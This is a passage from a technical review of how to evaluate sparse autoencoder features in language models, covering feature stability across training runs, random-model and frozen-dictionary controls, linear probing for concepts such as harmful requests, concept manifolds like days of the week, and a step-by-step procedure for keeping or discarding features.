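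The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much text it sees. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens. They kept the number of training steps the same and used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a match. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a match in the reference dictionary rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens and very close at 25 million. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has seen enough text for its features to settle.

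The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the random start, because it includes no second reference run. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. With different starts, even fewer features might have matched.

The examples also show why a weak match is little evidence that two dictionaries learned the same feature. One pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features fired on comparative adjectives and adverbs.

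### Predicting stability from one run

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. They trained three TopK dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, with 64 features active at a time. They called a feature stable if both other runs contained a match and unstable if neither did. They left out features that had a match in only one of the other runs or fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens.

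A simple classifier then predicted whether each feature was stable or unstable, using six statistics that need only one run. Its AUC was 0.869, meaning it had an 86.9% chance of ranking a random stable feature above a random unstable one. Firing frequency alone gave an AUC of 0.610.

| Statistic | AUC alone | Fall in AUC if removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
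| Error added by silencing, where the feature fires | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Average activation, where the feature fires | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder direction | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 | 0.004 |

*Neighbour crowding* is the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Lim and colleagues found that crowded features were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while directions in a crowded region could rotate.

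The matches in crowded regions seem genuine, even though a crowded region offers more chances of an accidental match. When the researchers compared the activations of matched features on the same tokens, the median correlation was 0.90 for the best match but at most 0.03 for the second best, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. These results also support the 0.7 threshold. The researchers suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run has to represent, but they haven't tested this.

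Lim and colleagues see this result as evidence that a shared subspace doesn't explain their matches. It doesn't contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' account of unstable features, though, because the correlations were measured only for stable ones. Runs could agree on individual features in some regions but divide other regions differently.

The AUC of 0.869 applies only to fairly clear cases, because the researchers left out features that matched in just one run. Of the features with a true reappearance rate of 50%, half would be left out, a quarter labelled stable and a quarter labelled unstable, which adds noise to the labels. A separate experiment with shorter training used five runs instead of three, and crowding alone predicted stability better there (0.857 instead of 0.812).

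The classifier transferred well to larger Pythia models but had to be rescaled to work on GPT-2 small. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.85 on Pythia-160M and 0.82 on Pythia-410M, almost as well as classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, because the error added by silencing a feature varied 142 times as much there and dominated the prediction. Rescaling each statistic to GPT-2's average and spread, which needs no labels, raised the score to 0.77, compared with 0.82 for a classifier trained on GPT-2's labels.

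The classifier transferred less well between stages of training. When it was fitted on dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens and applied to dictionaries trained on a billion, it scored 0.70. In a dictionary with 256 features active at a time, 69% of the features were dead and only 3% were stable, and even a classifier fitted to that dictionary scored 0.71. Lim and colleagues didn't test other types of autoencoder or several layers of one model. The classifier is best used to choose which features to check by retraining, after rescaling the statistics for the dictionary being studied.

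Each of the three studies of random starts trained all its runs on the same text in the same order, which probably made the dictionaries easier to match. The features they count as stable reappeared when the starting values changed, but the studies did not test whether those features would also reappear with different data.

### Readable features from random models

Retraining can't show whether a feature reflects something the model learned or just a pattern in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) investigated this question in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised parameters. Some copies kept the original *embeddings*, the vectors with which a model first represents each token, while others had those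 randomised too.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored descriptions for 100 features from each dictionary. In the larger models, the fuzzing scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained model. In another control, each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so nothing in the input identified the word. Scores then fell to about chance, which shows that the scoring method doesn't give high scores to every feature.

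A random model can produce readable features because it doesn't erase the structure of its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists the concepts present and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few concepts are present in new directions, and an autoencoder may be able to find them. Real models also contain non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small artificial tests that random networks can preserve or even increase this sparsity.

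The random models had simpler features than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues measured this by *token entropy*, −Σ πᵥ log πᵥ, where πᵥ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token v in its strongest examples. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on one token and about 2.1 for one that fires equally on eight. It generally stayed low in the random models but rose from layer to layer in the trained ones. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is good, since features from the control with changing token vectors also had it.

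According to a reply in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring method. This is plausible because a feature that fires on one word is easy to describe, and its description is easy to score. Bricken and colleagues had found many such features in a one-layer model with random weights, but their interpretability scores still separated the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random models at their smallest model sizes.

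Heap and colleagues show that a dictionary can have a high average interpretability score without capturing what the model learned to compute. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

Stability distinguishes trained models from random ones much better than detection scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random parameters and found few stable features, whereas a large share were stable in the trained model. This difference held across a wide range of matching thresholds. Features from the random model could still get high detection scores.

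### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder directions the same way. In a third, the *soft-frozen decoder*, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

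The frozen versions scored up to 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. The table gives other results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score measures how accurately the best single feature identifies a known concept, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing feature values can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

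| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single frozen version matched the fully trained dictionary on every measure. The near-equal scores for interpretability and editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, while the best probing score came from the fixed decoder. Across two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But the gaps were often small, and a random dictionary shouldn't come this close if the tests measured only what training had discovered.

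The probing result arises because the test picks the best of 73,728 features, and some of them will track a concept by chance. A high probing score therefore reflects the size of the dictionary more than the quality of a typical feature.

The interpretability result is harder to draw conclusions from, because the soft-frozen dictionary is much less random than its name suggests. Its encoder is still trained, and the encoder determines when a feature fires, which is all that a description score measures. The fixed encoder is a better control for interpretability, and about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything learned in training.

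The decoder in the soft-frozen version can also learn part of a real concept. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value r can have the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any unit direction perpendicular to r. If u is the direction of a real concept, the feature has a similarity of 0.6 to it, so it can carry a substantial part of that concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction will almost never have a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept, but this doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6 after training.

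Their stricter version, which requires a similarity of 0.95, partly answers this objection. It reduced the share available for u from 0.6 to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Success on these tests therefore doesn't require decoder directions close to the model's own.

Korznikov and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary autoencoders also rely on small adjustments to random directions. After 5% of training in one JumpReLU run, most decoder directions were still close to their starting values, but explained variance had already reached 80%, compared with 86% at the end. The matching results suggest that the hypothesis can't be true of stable features. Suppose two runs start from unrelated directions r₁ and r₂ and learn the same concept u without moving further than the soft-frozen limit. Their directions would be 0.8r₁ + 0.6u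 and 0.8r₂ + 0.6u, and their similarity would be only about 0.6², or 0.36. To match at 0.7, both features must have moved much further from their random starts.

### Recovering known directions

The frozen controls show that a poor dictionary can score well, but they don't identify which features of a normal dictionary are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test can identify wrong features because the true directions are known. In that test, all four types of autoencoder missed most of the true directions when some were much more common than others, though TopK did best.

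Uneven frequency is only part of the explanation. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK found only three and JumpReLU and Matryoshka found almost none. A direction counted as found if the similarity was above 0.8. The other three types still explained about 67% of the variance. The researchers suggest that TopK's fixed limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK was also best on *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial concepts are correlated. Its average best similarity to the true directions was 0.64 at k = 20, compared with 0.31–0.44 for the other types.

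This advantage may not carry over to language models. On Gemma, frozen TopK autoencoders came about as close to fully trained ones as the other frozen types did, and TopK features were among the less stable ones in GPT-2. The artificial task may also be harder than the real one in one respect, because it has 20 active directions for 100 dimensions, or one for every five. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of 200–250 active directions for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is right, that layer has about one for every ten. The recovery rates are therefore better evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct well without finding the right features than they are of how many features are wrong in real models.

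### Using a control to judge a feature

To apply these controls to a single feature, a researcher can train a frozen or random-model dictionary with the same settings and score a few hundred of its features with the same describer, judge and kind of passages. The researcher can then compare the original feature's score with theirs. If a third of the control features score as high, the score is weak evidence for the feature. Korznikov and colleagues recommend comparing separately on each test, since a dictionary can beat the controls on one test and not on another.

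A feature can be meaningful even if it scores no better than the controls. For example, a random model can produce a perfectly accurate feature for the word "nature", but a trained model may also represent and use that word. The description score can't show whether the model uses such a feature. Testing this requires silencing or amplifying it. If a feature reappears after retraining, it is less likely to be an accident of the random start, but it may still not represent a concept, as Nanda's recurring direction for nearly dead features showed.

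## Deciding whether the method failed or the concept is diffuse

When no readable feature matches a concept, the autoencoder may have failed to isolate something the model represents cleanly, or the concept may be diffuse, meaning that the model spreads it over several directions or a continuous region. To investigate a known concept, such as harmful requests, a researcher can label examples and test which features carry it. If the researcher has only an unreadable feature, they must work out which other features it belongs with.

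### Probing for a known concept

A known concept is the easier case, because linear probes can show where the information is. The researcher needs labelled passages with and without the concept, plus a test set from a different source to catch probes that rely on accidents of the training data. The next step is to train the same kind of probe on five inputs:

1. the raw activation vector x, which sets the standard for the others
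2. the value of the best single feature
3. the values of the best few features, for example 5 and then 20
4. the reconstruction x̂
5. the reconstruction error, r = x − x̂

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) chooses the features whose average value differs most between training passages with and without the concept.

| The probe works on | The probe fails on | Likely explanation |
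|---|---|---|
| Raw vector, single feature | – | One feature carries the concept |
| Raw vector, few features | Single feature | The concept is split between features, or diffuse |
| Raw vector, reconstruction | Single feature, few features | The concept is spread over many features, or the ranking missed the right ones |
| Raw vector, error | Reconstruction | The dictionary missed the concept |
| – | Raw vector | Inconclusive |

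The method can partly succeed. Running the same search on an untrained autoencoder of the same width shows how much of the best feature's score is due to chance.

### Harmful requests

Smith and colleagues ran most of this sequence on requests with harmful intent, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and also tested on unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model comply with a harmful request. A probe on the raw vectors was almost perfect everywhere, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single feature could fit even the training prompts. A set of about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

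Probing the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the raw vector lowered performance by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had lost some of what made the raw probe robust. Training it further on chat data closed about half of the gap between its features and the raw probe. The model hadn't changed, so that half of the gap was a failure of the method.

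The cause of the remaining gap is less clear. Smith and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may still lack some of the relevant directions, or that features for accidental patterns may look as useful as features for harm. In their early datasets, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that fired on question marks separated the two classes well. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, and the raw probe may combine many smaller concepts into a category that matters to people. In that case, even a perfect dictionary would have no feature for harmful intent.

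### Pruning spurious features

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broader comparison that Peng and colleagues cite, which covers 113 tasks. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several probes, then chose again with a feature-based probe added to the options. They chose the feature-based probe for only 14 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered average performance on test data.

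Probes trained on SAE features often performed worse than probes trained on raw activations when the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language. To test whether spurious features were the cause, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight best features for each of three badly affected tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance. On two tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, recognising politicians, the paper reports a rise of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight features, which makes sense only if the AUC fell.

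The gains were much smaller than the original drop in performance, so spurious features explain little of it. A better explanation is that relevant features are narrower than they look. The best feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. It fired more strongly on the English phrase than on translations into 15 other languages, and not at all on the French one. A feature like this could be one of several that divide a concept by language. Repeating the search on French text would show whether another feature detects the French phrase.

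Wrong labels can also make a good feature look bad. One feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than the raw probe did.

### Telling a split concept from a diffuse one

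If a few features together capture a concept that no single feature does, the next step is to check whether they fire on the same inputs. The features of a split concept fire on different inputs, and each can be interpreted alone. When the concept is diffuse, several features tend to fire together in varying amounts, and none makes much sense without the others.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) provides a method for finding features that fire on different examples of the same concept. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 bird photos show a striped belly, and that one feature fires on 60 of them and on nothing else, which gives it an F1 score of 0.75. The method sets those 60 photos aside and searches for the feature that best covers the other 40. If a second feature fires on 30 of these and on 5 photos without stripes, counting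 a photo as striped when either feature fires raises the F1 score to 0.92. The search stops when adding another feature no longer helps, or when the group reaches a maximum size, which was three in the main experiments.

Klotz and colleagues tested this method on dictionaries for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For all four types of autoencoder, groups of features matched people's labels better than single features did, but both scored well below probes on the raw activations. Untrained dictionaries also scored higher as they got wider, so the researchers subtracted those scores when comparing widths. Because the method ignores how strongly each feature fires, it suits split concepts better than diffuse ones. If a probe that weights the features' values does much better than the either-or rule, that suggests the concept is diffuse, because how strongly the features fire matters.

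A group of features can also match the labels because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a spotted breast, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off. On the bird photos, the features of wider TopK dictionaries generally matched the labels better but responded much worse to the edits. The same check works on text if the researcher rewrites each passage so that only the concept changes.

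### What the reconstruction error can show

The raw probe itself gives a quick estimate of how much of a concept the dictionary missed. If w is the direction that the probe learned, its score for an activation vector is

w · x = w · b + f₁(w · d₁) + … + fₘ(w · dₘ) + w · r

The average of each term over passages with the concept, minus its average over passages without it, shows how much of the probe's signal comes from each feature and how much from the error. Suppose the concept raises the score by 5 points on average. If one feature supplies 4 of them, that feature carries most of the signal. If 20 features supply 0.2 each and the error supplies the remaining point, the dictionary has captured most of the concept but split it across many features. If the error supplies 4 points, the dictionary has missed most of the concept. The breakdown is only as reliable as w, which may include directions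 that are merely correlated with the concept.

Training a separate probe on the error is a more direct test, but the probe's success is evidence of a missed concept only if it does clearly worse on the reconstruction. If the reconstruction were 0.9x, the error would be 0.1x, and a probe could read every concept from the error as well as from x, even though the dictionary had missed nothing. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that reconstructions from the Gemma Scope dictionaries were in fact about 10% shorter than the original vectors.

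In dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the reconstruction error followed regular patterns. A linear function of the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vector, and another predicted most of the variation in its size. Shrinkage explained only part of this predictability. Wide dictionaries also tended to reconstruct poorly the same tokens that narrow ones did. These results suggest that dictionaries systematically fail to learn some regions of activation space.

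The part of the error that the formula can't predict may be a different kind of failure. In the middle layers, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 shrank the predictable part but left the unpredictable part about the same size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark infer that the concepts a wider dictionary would learn are mainly in the predictable part. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the predictable part left 54% of the variation unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its features were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences support the inference but are small. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

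None of this identifies which concepts the error contains, and Smith and colleagues report no probe on the error for harmful intent. To test a particular concept, a researcher can train a wider dictionary, or a second one on the error alone. If a concept that was readable only from the error then gets its own feature, the original dictionary had failed to capture it. If the concept still appears only in fragments, a diffuse representation becomes more likely.

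### Why a failed probe proves little

If a probe fails on the raw vectors, the model may still represent the concept. The probe may have been trained on too few examples, too many wrong labels, or the wrong layer or token. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly probed the last token of each passage, whereas Smith and colleagues got their best results by taking the largest value over all tokens.

Even with perfect data, a linear probe can detect only certain arrangements. Suppose the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle in a plane. A probe on that plane draws a straight line, which can separate Saturday and Sunday from the rest because they are next to each other. No straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. If yoga classes were on those three days, a probe for "days with a yoga class" would fail on that plane even though the model represents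 every day perfectly. A more flexible classifier could succeed, but it might also compute something that the model doesn't.

Some representations may not fit in any low-dimensional linear subspace. Engels, Smith and Tegmark cite Róbert Csordás and others, who found "onion-like" representations of this kind in recurrent networks. A failed linear probe is therefore a reason to try other layers, tokens and classifiers, and it isn't much evidence that the concept is absent unless those attempts also fail.

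### How a circle becomes many features

Without a known concept, the researcher has nothing to label and has to start from the feature's relations with other features. For example, a feature that fires on 1903, 1913, 1923 and so on looks arbitrary alone, but it makes sense next to features that respond to the decade, because together they identify the year. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found features of both kinds in dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. They use *manifold* to mean a curved, low-dimensional shape on which a model arranges the values of a concept, such as years along a curve.

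Days of the week are the best-studied example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that groups of features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B reconstruct the days in order around a circle. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

The training loss helps explain why an autoencoder would break a circle into pieces. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, four features pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point exactly, with up to two active at once and an average total activation of 1.27. If 24 evenly spaced features each cover a short arc instead, only the nearest one fires, so total activation is about 1 and the average squared error is less than 0.006. With a sparsity penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.127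 with four features and 0.105 with 24, so training favours the 24 features.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders of different widths on a circle and found that the loss kept falling as width increased, until dozens of features covered the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues call it *capture* when a small, fixed group of features reconstructs the whole shape, and *shattering* when each feature covers its own piece. *Dilution* falls between the two, with many overlapping features, some of them redundant. They tested five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using shapes for concepts such as colour, temperature and the days of the week. On average, the autoencoders needed many more features than a shape has dimensions, which puts them in the dilution range. Each feature in such a group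 may cover an odd-looking part of the concept, which would make the feature hard to describe.

### Finding the group

Engels and colleagues look for groups by comparing decoder directions. They link every pair of features whose cosine similarity exceeds a cutoff and treat each connected set as a group. This works best when many features cover the shape, because neighbours then have similar directions. It can fail when there are only a few. Seven evenly spaced day features in a plane would have these similarities:

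| Pair | Angle | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 |
| Monday and Thursday | 154° | −0.90 |

Monday's nearest neighbours would be Sunday and Tuesday, and a cutoff of 0.7 would miss even those. In a real model, the directions may share a component for "day of the week" that makes them more alike. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies *k-subspace clustering* to decoder directions, which partly avoids the problem. This method groups directions that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, so it can put Monday and Thursday together even though they point in nearly opposite directions.

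Joint firing gives separate evidence. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of relatedness on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Decoder similarity failed to separate the three groups. The measures that worked best were how often one feature fires when another does, and the couplings in an *Ising model*, a formula from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to, after allowing for the other features. The features in a captured shape mostly have positive couplings. In a shattered shape, the couplings are strongly negative because only one piece fires at a time. A strong coupling in either direction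 is a reason to study two features together.

Nine features are too few to show which measure is best in general. In a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one that tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping an unreliable workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the pattern. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead assumes that each concept may occupy a subspace of several dimensions.

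### Plotting the group

To plot a group of features, Engels and colleagues reconstruct each activation vector from that group alone, leaving out tokens on which none of its features fires. They plot these reconstructions along the directions of greatest variation and colour each point by its token. In GPT-2, the circle of days appears along the second and third directions, so a plot of only the first two would have hidden it. Bhalla and colleagues got a more faithful picture by projecting the original activation vectors onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions, which avoids some of the encoder's distortions.

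A shape in the plot may still be a combination of simpler concepts. Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible only if it passes two tests, each of which can be scored on a plot.

The first test checks whether the shape in the plot splits into independent parts. Latitude and longitude, for example, may form a map, but if they vary independently, two separate concepts explain it just as well. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations of the plot. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another, so an index near zero means that the shape splits into independent parts.

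The second test checks for concepts that never occur together, such as dog breeds. It uses the *mixture index*, which is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. A high value suggests that the plot combines separate concepts, one of which is inactive on most points. On both measures, the circle of days looked less reducible than a typical group of features.

### Retraining at another width

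Training a dictionary of a different width can show whether an unreadable feature is an artifact of the current dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares dictionaries by adding a feature from a wide one to a narrow one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature contains information that the narrow dictionary missed. If it gets worse, the narrow dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

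Testing every feature in the wide dictionary by adding it to the narrow one takes a lot of computation, but decoder similarity can serve as a shortcut. In GPT-2, features whose closest match in the narrow dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. The cutoff for Gemma Scope was 0.4, so a researcher should recalibrate it for each pair of dictionaries by adding a sample of features and checking whether the reconstruction improves.

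In one of their examples, a small dictionary misses a concept that a larger one finds. A dictionary of 1,536 features for GPT-2 has a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the closest features in a dictionary of 768 have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where the "make sure" feature fires, the smaller dictionary's squared error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary had no feature for this phrase because it was too small, so we don't need to suppose that the concept is diffuse.

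Other features in a wide dictionary resemble several features in a narrow one, which suggests that they are composites. To split such features into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder used about four of its features to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so a list of readable parts can leave out much of a feature.

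If the concept is instead diffuse, autoencoders of different widths should divide the same region into different numbers of pieces, and none should produce a single clean feature. Retraining at the same width should also rearrange the pieces, which may be what happens with unstable features that occupy the same region across training runs.

Widening the dictionary may even make the fragments more numerous without revealing much else. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many features to spend on each concept. In their model, α describes how quickly concepts become rarer as one goes down the list from the most common, and β describes how quickly the loss on a manifold falls as it gets more features. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that a dictionary of width N finds grows only in proportion to

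N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only 5.6 times as many concepts, because common manifolds take up most of the new features. In one simulation with a single manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they trained autoencoders on artificial points whose distance from the centre varied, extra features soon stopped helping, and the autoencoders did not break the shape into ever smaller pieces. If real manifolds vary in the same way, the problem may not arise. Many features whose nearest neighbours have a decoder similarity close to 1 would be a sign of the problem, but duplicate features produce the same pattern.

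### What would count against a diffuse concept

An obvious objection is that "diffuse" can excuse any failure. A researcher can nearly always find features related to an unreadable one, plot them together and see some kind of shape. To be worth anything, the claim has to name the concept and the group of features, and then make predictions on new text that could turn out wrong. Any of these results would count against it:

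- A better dictionary has a single feature that does as well as the raw probe. The original failure then lay with the method, as about half of the gap did for harmful requests.
- Random groups with the same number of features and similar firing frequencies predict the concept equally well.
- A concept that is supposed to be continuous has no activation vectors between its main values, even on text that expresses intermediate ones.
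- Moving an activation vector along the supposed shape doesn't change the model's output in the expected order.

The last two results are evidence specifically against a continuous region. A concept could still be spread over several directions without having intermediate values.

Even the circle of days may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early Monday" shift the activation vector towards the previous day, as if the circle also represented time within a day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

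They then steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation vector halfway towards the next day on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day, but not in the gaps between days on the circle.

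Prompts that were undecided between two days didn't fill the gaps either. Their activation vectors usually stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre. On ordinary web text, the points formed seven separate clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted a shift that the surrounding text caused in all seven days together. Before the subtraction, the days seemed to spread into the gaps, mostly because of this shift.

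The model's output also changed in steps when the activation vector was moved steadily around the circle at layer 2, changing little near each day and quickly in between. The change was smoother at layer 28, close to the output. This may explain why other researchers saw smooth changes when steering between days, since a change at a late layer affects the output scores more directly.

The evidence for seven separate states is strong, but it covers only one concept, and the names of the days are seven separate words. The scores for those words produced part of the stepped pattern, although a weaker pattern remained without them. Gupta and colleagues don't dismiss the circle, since the order of the days is real and the model may use it. But if the days are separate states, one clean feature for each day is a correct result, and a continuous concept can't be the reason a dictionary produces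 unreadable fragments. Colour varies continuously, so it would be a better test of whether models have continuous concepts, but they leave it for future work.

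## When to keep, redescribe, group or discard a feature

No researcher can run every test on every feature. The experts who worked with Kim and colleagues took between half a minute and a minute over most judgements. At one minute per feature, a single pass through a dictionary of 16,384 features would take 273 hours, and a pass through one of 262,144 features would take about 4,400. The tests therefore need an order, a limit on the time each one gets, and a small set of outcomes:

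- *Keep* the feature if its description holds on new text and it passes the test that its intended use requires.
- *Redescribe* it if its examples or its effects on the output share a pattern that the current description misses.
- *Study it as part of a group* if it makes sense only beside other features.
- *Set it aside as undecided* if the examples are too few or the tests disagree, and note what evidence would settle the matter.
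- *Discard* it if a large enough sample shows no pattern in its examples, its effects or its relations to other features.

Discarding a feature means leaving it out of interpretation and out of claims about the model. The feature stays in the dictionary, and its contribution stays in the reconstruction. Deleting it would change the activation vector that every later measurement uses, and the errors from thousands of deletions could add up. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how features in an image-generating model influence one another, examines only the most influential features. It adds the contributions of the rest to labelled error terms, so the total stays the same apart from a few very small amounts.

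### An ordered procedure

Before opening the feature's page, the researcher writes down what the feature is for and which scores would count as a pass, because it is too easy to adjust the pass mark after seeing the result.

| Step | Work | Limit per feature | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen | Compute firing frequency, the lengths of both directions and the nearest neighbours | No reading | Discard if a direction has zero length or the feature never fires on a large, relevant sample |
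| 2. Read | Read 40 examples from all activation strengths and write a hypothesis before looking at the description | 10 minutes | Step 3 |
| 3. Score | Test the description on new passages, including near misses | Two samples of text | Step 7 if it passes on both |
| 4. Redescribe | Try both kinds of example, a second describer, and the spelling and context checks | Four descriptions, 15 minutes | Redescribe and repeat step 3 |
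| 5. Check effects | Read the promoted tokens and amplify the feature at three strengths | 10 minutes | Redescribe by effect |
| 6. Check neighbours | Look for features with similar directions or related firing | 10 minutes, or an hour if a group appears | Study as part of a group |
| 7. Test for the purpose | Measure missed cases, effects or both | Depends on the cost of an error | Keep |

If the researcher finds no pattern by the end of step 6, they discard the feature. But if the sample held fewer than about 100 firings from separate documents, marking the feature "undecided" is safer.

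The limits are starting points that no study has tested. Kim and colleagues took about eight hours to label their 233 reference features, or two minutes each, so ten minutes allows a slow first reading. A researcher runs retraining and random controls once for the whole dictionary, so they are not steps here, though the controls help set the pass mark for step 3. If a feature fails to reappear after retraining, that is a reason to trust it less but not enough to discard it, even though silencing unstable features does little damage on average.

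Reading comes before scoring because a passing score is weak evidence. In Kim and colleagues' reference set, 58% of noisy features and 84% of well-explained ones passed scoring. At those rates, if half of all features are noisy, a pass lowers the chance that a feature is noisy only from 50% to 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.84), or 41%.

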